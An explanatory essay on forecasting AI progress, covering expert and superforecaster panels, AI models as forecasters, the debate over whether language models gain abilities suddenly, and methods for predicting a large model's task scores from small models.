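In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to collect forecasts regularly over three years. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, but some short-range forecasts already look too low.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This was about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the test was small. A reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2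 had solved five of them, and the best earlier models had solved three between them.

METR's time horizon is a larger and better-known measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

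The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation of the slower trend that METR had measured since 2019. When the survey opened, 255 days were left in 2026. If the horizon doubles every 212 days, it grows in that time from 1.5 hours to 1.5 × 2^(255/212), or about 3.5 hours. A doubling time of 89 days, METR's estimate for models released since 2024, gives about 11 hours, far above the panel's median. Nobody knows whether the panel extrapolated from the slower trend.

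The same experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. That date may also be too late, but a programming test is only weak evidence of this, because the panel's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The wording of questions has also led to misreported results. An early survey asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected that an expert could be sure 23% of the panel would choose an answer without believing that answer had a 23% chance of being true.

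### AI models as forecasters

ForecastBench, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by AI models with those of superforecasters on subjects such as share prices, armed conflict and politics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. A LEAP survey published in February had asked when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

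Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its main objection is fair. The superforecasters answered in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so their results can be compared only through a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans to question superforecasters again. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be chance.

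Models do much worse when they have to predict scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, most of them from leading journals and widely read AI papers. They turned these into questions and compared six models on advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

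When asked which of four approaches to a problem would succeed, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time. The weakest model was right 43.4% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The models did much worse when they had to propose an approach themselves, as MacIntyre's story of the wheel would lead one to expect. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the approach that worked.

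The six models were right between 45% and 53% of the time about whether an advance would occur at all. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 57% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because Wu and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for any leaning towards "yes" or "no", but even the adjusted scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The way the team made these questions explains part of the failure. They used a real paper's claim as the "yes" case and altered it to make a "no" case. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of compound strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", saying that such a narrow result was unlikely to appear by then. The answer was wrong because the result had appeared,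 but the reasoning was sensible. Almost any precise description of a future paper is unlikely to come true, and the "yes" questions contained only descriptions that had come true.

The collection also makes the models look too pessimistic about dates, because it includes only advances that appeared by March 2026. The median prediction was six and a half months late for GPT-5.4 and more than two years late for GPT-4o, an older model. A good forecaster who thought some advances might take until 2030 would also be late on average, because the collection leaves out any that do take that long.

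Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material and compared their answers to yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI. The people were right on 73% of the questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%, so the outcomes were at least partly predictable. However, the people answered after the events, and some may have partly remembered a result even though the team told them to skip anything they recognised.

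### What people forecast well

The most accurate forecasts were of next year's score on a test whose recent scores the forecasters could see. They were accurate partly because a score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no such limit. The median respondent expected models to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, and they failed 18%. That is an error of about a factor of two, the same as for revenue, although the Cybench forecast looks much more accurate than the revenue forecast when expressed as a score.

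A long record of past measurements didn't always help. Revenue figures were available, but the forecasts failed because growth became faster than most respondents thought plausible. The superforecasters of 2022 could also look up earlier benchmark scores. Both groups would have needed to foresee a change of pace, and past measurements contain little information about when the pace will change.

Forecasters underestimated AI's capability on the virology test and overestimated its impact in the laboratory trial and on public concern. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is also an impact, by half. The error in the laboratory trial is better explained by the lack of a comparable trial to start from. Forecasters had to guess how much a model's knowledge would help a beginner with cells and pipettes. When asked, with that trial's result available, about a repeat using newer models,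 they gave median forecasts of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

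## Whether language models gain abilities suddenly

Extending a trend assumes that the next model will be somewhat better than the last. In the early 2020s, researchers reported abilities that did not seem to fit this assumption. Arithmetic scores, for example, stayed near zero as models got larger, then rose steeply. Anyone forecasting from the small models' scores would have predicted that larger models would also score near zero.

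Another measurement of the same models, their *loss*, followed a regular pattern. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it by applying the formula for surprise to each token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text and averaging the results. As developers add parameters (the model's weights), text and computing power in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve, whose formula is called a *scaling law*.

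Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a language model's average loss is easier to predict than its individual abilities. They compared this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. One of their examples was OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which was trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of three-digit additions, the version with 13 billion solved 8%, and the version with 175 billion solved 80%. Additions make up a tiny share of all text, so a model can go from failing at them to solving most of them with almost no effect on its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues warned that a harmful ability might also be absent from every small model and appear in a large one.

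*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition researchers have argued about ever since. Wei and colleagues showed each model a few solved examples, gave it a new problem, and listed the size at which scores first rose clearly above chance. For three-digit addition and subtraction, that size was 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but 68 billion in Google's LaMDA, so the threshold depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the threshold.

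Their other striking example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, was also near chance with 62 billion parameters but clearly above it with 540 billion. A larger model was enough, so even people who knew GPT-3 well had proposed the wrong remedy.

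Both papers describe models that are very weak by the standards of 2026, but the dispute they started is about what a forecaster could have known. Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. That doesn't follow, because a model can make progress on a task while its score stays at zero. They had noticed this themselves on six of their tasks, where small models gave the correct answers increasing probability while their scores barely moved.

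### Ten tokens in a row

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, then

probability that the whole answer is right ≈ *p*^*L*

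The formula uses "≈" because it treats errors as independent, which they are not. For a ten-token answer, it gives the following results.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first step, from 0.5 to 0.9, removes four of the five expected errors, but the model still fails most questions. The next two steps together remove less than one error but raise the score from 35% to 90%.

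A steady fall in the loss can therefore produce a steep rise in the score. Suppose the loss on these answers starts at 1 bit per token, which corresponds to a *p* of 0.5, and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 18%, then 42%. On an ordinary graph, the first two scores are barely distinguishable from zero, so the later rise looks like a new ability.

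Small tests make gains in ability look more sudden than they are, because a model that answers correctly once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. Large gaps in size between models add to the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even gradual improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

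"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The same answers were scored first as entirely right or wrong, then by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. Under the second method the jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When the strict scoring was used with many more questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

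They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, one that requires an exact match with the correct answer and one that gives a point for ranking the correct option first. That percentage alone is weak evidence, since it depends on how many tests used those measures. As a better check, they took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the correct option. The jumps disappeared under the new score.

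The team also deliberately created an apparent jump by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly.

An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. His team's paper claims only that some reported abilities are mirages, and it expressly leaves open that language models have others that are real. The team couldn't query several of the models, including PaLM, so it couldn't test the Word in Context result.

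### When only a complete answer is useful

Even if all of this arithmetic is right, the jump may still matter, because a smoothly improving capability can have a sudden impact. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person or to nobody. A program that breaks into a computer usually fails if one of its instructions is wrong. For someone who needs 100 steps in a row to succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 37%. Unlike a count of nearly correct steps, the strict score describes what that person can do with the model.

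How suddenly an ability becomes useful depends on whether the user can tolerate failed attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who can tell at once whether each attempt worked has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries. That attacker could use the ability well before it showed up in a test. Someone who gets only one attempt, or can't recognise a correct answer, needs a reliable model. In other work, partial success is already useful, as when a translator corrects a draft with a few bad sentences.

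Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether people judge a model's answers as all-or-nothing. Their result is most useful to forecasters, who can extrapolate a fine-grained score because it shows progress early, then roughly calculate the strict score from the result. Developers have since tried more elaborate ways of predicting a large model's abilities from those of smaller models.

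### Jumps that a finer measure does not remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a jump that remained under continuous measures, which is evidence that scoring does not explain every jump. The researchers tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and arranged the models by their loss on ordinary text instead of their size. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved. The turning point remained when they replaced the usual score with the probability of the correct option, and also when they used the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps on other tasks.

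Other researchers look for jumps within the training of a single model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous statistics, including word length and the spread of vocabulary, changed abruptly within the same short stretch of training, though the loss curve did not show the change. The paper treats the agreement between the statistics as strong evidence against a measurement error, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the statistics all describe one model at one moment. A jump during training also does not imply the jump between model sizes that Wei and colleagues had described, since a small model and a large one could both learn the same thing abruptly at different times.

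*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden gains in ability, but not all. According to the review, it is still unresolved which changes in a model's behavior reflect real changes in its internal mechanisms.

### Luck in training

Before training starts, a computer fills the network with random weights and shuffles the training text. A number called the *random seed* determines both. Two models can have the same design, size and text and differ only in their seeds. Most studies of scale ignored this difference because they trained one model of each size.

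In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, models either could add the longer numbers or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with model size.

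Suppose models of five increasing sizes learn a task with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one of each might see three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another developer using different random seeds might find the jump at another size, or see a success followed by a failure. Zhao and colleagues found both steep and smooth curves in their own data by picking different seeds.

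The two groups remained when the team measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously, so strict scoring did not cause the split. The team did find one real threshold, in the number of layers. Models with a single layer never managed the longer additions, however wide they were. When the team kept the width fixed and added layers, successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Most models of a given size succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so anyone who had trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

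A second experiment used Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. The team replaced part of the smallest model with random weights and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, nearly every model scored close to zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero, while others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, or slightly more. With over 20%, all of them scored 25% or slightly more. The models near zero were failing to answer in the required format. Much of what "emerged" was therefore the ability to reply with one of the permitted options, which someone looking only at the scores could mistake for sudden knowledge of law or medicine.

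In the third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules, only one of which is correct in English. They were then tested on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but a few, by chance, learned the wrong rule perfectly and scored 0%, far below the smaller models.

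### Looking inside small models

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when it suddenly gains an ability (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). They used Pythia, a set of openly available models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models learned this while others of the same size never did, though they differed only in their seeds. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, and on average larger models learned it earlier.

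The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. A graph of probability can hide early progress, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat. But the team had better evidence from the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. To continue a repeated sequence, a model has to find where the current number occurred before and look at what followed it. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and concentrated it on the right places afterward.

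The researchers then took the copy saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved just after. This produced most of the missing ability without further training. The rest of the network could evidently already do its part, and the model had been failing because those heads attended to the wrong parts of the input.

To find out why some patterns are hard to learn, researchers trained models on artificial puzzles with a known solution. When they made the sequences longer but kept the rule the same, learning went from smooth to abrupt, and with the longest sequences the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Even those models learned almost immediately when the researchers nudged their attention towards the correct positions. Learning the puzzles resembles looking for one particular key among many, because the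 search gives no partial reward before the right one is found.

This suggests how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. The model may learn thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, so that the average loss across them falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed this explanation earlier, and Baherwani and colleagues think their results support it. However, their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Nobody has shown that an ability such as finding security flaws appears in the same way, and it may consist of so many smaller skills that it improves gradually.

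If chance matters in large models, negative results are less reassuring. When each training run has a 30% chance of producing an ability, a single model will lack it 70% of the time, and five models will all lack it about 17% of the time. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once. Testing that one model shows what it can do, but is weak evidence about what the next model of the same size can do.

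### What "emergence" means elsewhere

In physics and biology, "emergence" has little to do with sudden jumps. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, takes its defining feature to be novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. A glass of water is wet, for example, though a single water molecule isn't. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but McKenzie writes that nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

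For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires more than novelty, because the system must also become describable in a new and much shorter way. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking molecules. A jump in addition accuracy from 8% to 80% would not be enough to show emergence in this sense. Better evidence would be a compact procedure inside the network, such as one for carrying digits, that researchers could use to predict its answers without referring to millions of separate weights. The procedure would count even if it developed slowly.

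Another objection is that language models get a great deal from outside. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact, whereas a language model absorbs structure from an enormous amount of human writing, and training adjusts every one of its weights. Words such as "learned" or "trained" often describe the result well enough.

The objection is sound as far as vocabulary goes, and the loose usage has spread. Researchers now also speak of "emergent misalignment", which concerns behaviour, not capability. But the objection doesn't settle whether a forecaster should expect surprises. Baherwani and colleagues come closer than Wei and colleagues to the evidence Krakauer and colleagues want, because they identified a simple mechanism inside the model. However, a few attention patterns are still far from a short description of the whole network.

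According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues make the related argument that many supposedly separate abilities come from a single one, learning from the examples in a question. On this view, larger models are better at such learning and combine it with memory and knowledge of language. If that is right, a forecaster has fewer things to predict, but an error about how well models use examples would affect forecasts for dozens of tasks at once.

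### Three separate claims

People who say that language models gain abilities suddenly may mean that measured performance jumps, that the model's underlying ability jumps, or that the gain is unpredictable, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A sudden jump in a language model's score on a task may come from how the answers are scored rather than from a sudden change in ability. Researchers can check this by scoring the same answers another way, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's arithmetic.

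An ability emerges abruptly within a model if something in the network changes quickly, either during training or from one model size to the next. The model's score may not show this, because many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth loss curve, and performance on a test that requires ten skills may improve slowly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. The evidence that this happens is good for small models, where researchers can compare many training runs with different random seeds and alter the attention heads, but it is still limited for large ones.

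How predictable an ability is depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew how often small models got each digit right could have foreseen much of the jump in GPT-3's accuracy at addition, but someone who had only scores that counted fully correct answers could not. When an ability depends on the random seed, even a perfectly informed forecaster might be able to give only a probability. The turning point in MMLU scores was partly predictable. Researchers can predict a planned model's loss fairly well, but they learned the loss at which the turning point occurs only after some models had passed it.

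An ability can also improve gradually and still surprise everyone because nobody had tried it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to play a role in the story. Players discovered that the right inputs could get the model to discuss any subject, which GPT-3 had been able to do before the game existed.

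## Predicting a large model's abilities from small models

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand what it will be able to do. Small models are cheap to train, and their loss falls along a smooth curve as they grow. Most forecasters therefore first predict the large model's loss from the computing power planned for its training, then predict its score on a task from that loss.

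### How the two steps work

The scaling law for the loss usually has this form:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Training requires roughly 6*ND* calculations. The forecaster trains a series of small models and finds the values of the other five quantities that best fit their losses. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

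For the step from loss to score, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, it could be

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(*k*(loss − *L*₀)))

Here *L*₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. This step can use the model's loss on the correct answers instead of its loss on general text. Meta forecast scores for its Llama 3 models this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

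Suppose the loss falls by a fifth each time computing power grows tenfold. The table gives the scores for two possible curves, one with *k* = 6 and *L*₀ = 1.2, the other with *k* = 4 and *L*₀ = 1.1.

| Computing power | Loss | Score, steeper curve | Score, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.60 | 31% | 34% |
| 100 | 1.28 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 81% | 68% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smallest models can't tell which curve is right. The curves' scores for those models differ by at most three points, which a 200-question test is too short to detect reliably, but their forecasts for the largest model differ by more than 12 points. If all the small models score 25%, their scores show no trend to fit a curve to.

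An error in the predicted loss also carries over into the score. If the loss at 100 units of computing power turns out 5% higher than predicted, the steeper curve gives a score of 47% instead of 54%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error on a large scale. An influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text. By the time another study found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, developers had trained several large models on too little text.

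### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's abilities because this could improve its decisions about safety and release. Its best-known forecast was of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and did not use the loss. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI took the logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem, averaged these logarithms, and fitted a curve to the results from smaller models. The curve let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's result from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

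Averaging logarithms gives a model as much credit for going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred as for going from one in ten to certain success. It also requires every model to succeed sometimes, since zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore shows that developers can extrapolate an ability a long way once small models have a little of it, but not whether they can predict abilities that small models lack. OpenAI noted that even on HumanEval, larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, although the average improved smoothly.

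### The wrong options move too

Performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast for its own reasons, though it looks easier to forecast than programming. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve well-known benchmarks. They followed each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final score, and checked at every stage how closely the result correlated with computing power.

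A language model spreads its probability over every token it could produce, so the options listed in a multiple-choice question may receive only a small part of it. The probability of the correct option grew steadily with computing power. On a test of school science, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options, as most scoring methods do, reduced the share of questions with such a correlation to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

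Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from small models because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 1% and the best wrong one 0.8%, while a larger model gives them 3% and 4%. The correct option's probability has tripled, but the model's answer has changed from right to wrong. Even knowing the correct option's exact probability isn't enough to tell whether the model will choose it. If that probability is 40%, the model answers correctly when the other three options share the rest equally, but incorrectly when one of them gets 50%.

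Such shifts don't cancel out over a whole test, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score had removed some apparent jumps in the team's earlier work, but it did not restore the lost correlation, so a score can improve without a jump and still be hard to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of the right and wrong options tend to rise together, perhaps because larger models get better at identifying what an answer should look like. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The team left open whether such forecasts could be made accurate.

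### How often a smooth curve exists

Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how common these problems are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks that another group had used to show that loss predicts scores. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved along a curve that one could extrapolate. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

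To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure their loss on a separate collection, and even the choice of that collection affected the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages changed which of two training collections looked better.

The team also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects and found that three had clearly different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

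The BoolQ result means that the 39% figure depends on the experiments as much as on the tasks. With a wider range of models, some of the 28 irregular tasks might have looked regular. Still, a developer who fits a curve to results from her own small models has the same problem, because she can't know in advance whether her range is wide enough.

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and left out the intermediate step. Their formula links the score *Q* directly to the computing power *C*:

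−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

Researchers first rescale multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If *α* is 0.2, a model that scores 20% would score 36% with ten times the computing power and 53% with a hundred times.

They fitted this formula to their smaller runs and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often matched the small models very closely but forecast the large ones badly, which the team attributes to errors in the first step growing in the second. The direct formula's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because its average error was 4.7% in a separate comparison over all twelve benchmarks, with the largest errors on programming and mathematics.

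The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the groups worked under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple kept the mixture of training text fixed, used 20 tokens of text per parameter, and fitted the curve only to scores at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues analysed other researchers' results without standardizing these choices. A company that controls its own training can meet the Apple team's conditions, but only for abilities its small models already have. When the Apple team trained models only on ordinary web pages, they scored no better than chance in programming and mathematics.

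### Learning the curves from data

A single formula may not fit all tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead. They used data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network forecasts a model's scores over the last 80% of its training from its scores during the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 words of ordinary text.

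The predictor's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. Its ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. It also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks that were not in its training data.

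The comparison favoured the S-shaped curve in that Hu and colleagues supplied it with the model's true future loss, which no forecaster would have. But it also favoured the network, because only the network was given the model's scores so far. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the curve with a network that could use those early scores, and only 10% came from the word probabilities. The network also has a different task, which is to forecast how a model will do later in its own training. The developer must therefore have already begun the expensive run, although she could still stop it early.

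Some error in any forecast is unavoidable because the score itself fluctuates. For *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI saved copies of models near the end of training, when little should change. On a science test, the scores of models with a billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 points between copies. The team then used small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, and the errors tended to be larger on tasks where scores fluctuated more. A forecast that misses by only one point on such a task may be lucky. Averaging scores across several saved copies improved the forecasts.

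### How small a model can be

Predictions of loss from computing power have looked unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters, and many researchers had concluded that useful experiments need bigger models. Lourie and colleagues argue that the problem is how people train small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each step changes the weights. Small models are very sensitive to these choices. Of the combinations the team tried, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% with 134 million.

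The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million. When it tried four combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, it found no scaling law. With 64 combinations it found an imprecise law, and with 256 an accurate one. Each of the smallest models takes less than an hour to train on one chip, so the search is practical.

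Predicting far beyond the 268-million model was harder. The team made several independent estimates of the same law, each from 128 training runs. The estimates agreed near the sizes tested but diverged at larger ones, mainly because results from small models provide little information about *E*, the loss that can never be removed. This uncertainty could affect the choice of design. Of two ways of arranging a network's layers, one was better at every size the team tried, but the prediction of whether the other would overtake it at larger sizes depended on whether the team assumed that both had the same *E*.

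### Training small models on the task

All these forecasts of task scores work best when some existing model already does better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to forecast an ability before any model reaches that point. They found that fine-tuning models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more fine-tuning examples it appeared in even weaker ones.

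They described the score by a flat line that turns upwards at a certain loss:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

In this formula, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears and *B* is the score from guessing. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, approximately as

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

The forecaster can estimate *k*, *α* and *C* by fine-tuning many copies of a small model with different numbers of examples. She then calculates *E* for a model that has had no fine-tuning and is given only the handful of solved examples that a user might put in a question. She expects an ordinary model to acquire the ability at that loss.

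The researchers tested the method on a family of open models. The versions with 3 billion parameters performed at or near chance on four tasks that the larger ones had learned. Using only the 3-billion versions, the method accurately predicted the point at which models begin to improve on each task. The researchers then withheld the better-trained versions to see how early the forecast would have worked.

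| Task | Computing power needed for the ability, relative to the models behind the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues point out that these factors are small compared with the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast. The leading models' training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since GPT-2. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 gives at most about a year's warning and a factor of 1.9 about five months. Snell's team also knew when the abilities had appeared, and could use that knowledge to choose the form of its equations.

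The method produced one forecast whose outcome was not yet known. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The method predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

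Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning brings an ability forward. It may speed up a change that further training would have caused, or it may bring out something the model could already almost do. The method could fail for work that combines many skills, such as running a long project on a computer, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples often does little for a model's general abilities. For a dangerous ability, though, the fine-tuned small models are useful evidence in themselves, because anyone with the same examples can repeat the fine-tuning if the weights are public.

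### A precursor inside the network

Another approach is to monitor the network's components during training. Howe (2026) applied it in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues also studied. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. To predict "Curie", one attention head has to find the word that followed "Marie" the first time. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that links each word to the one before it, so that "Curie" carries the information that it came after "Marie". The head in the earlier layer should therefore form first.

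Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The models acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The earlier head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to then. The models formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match).

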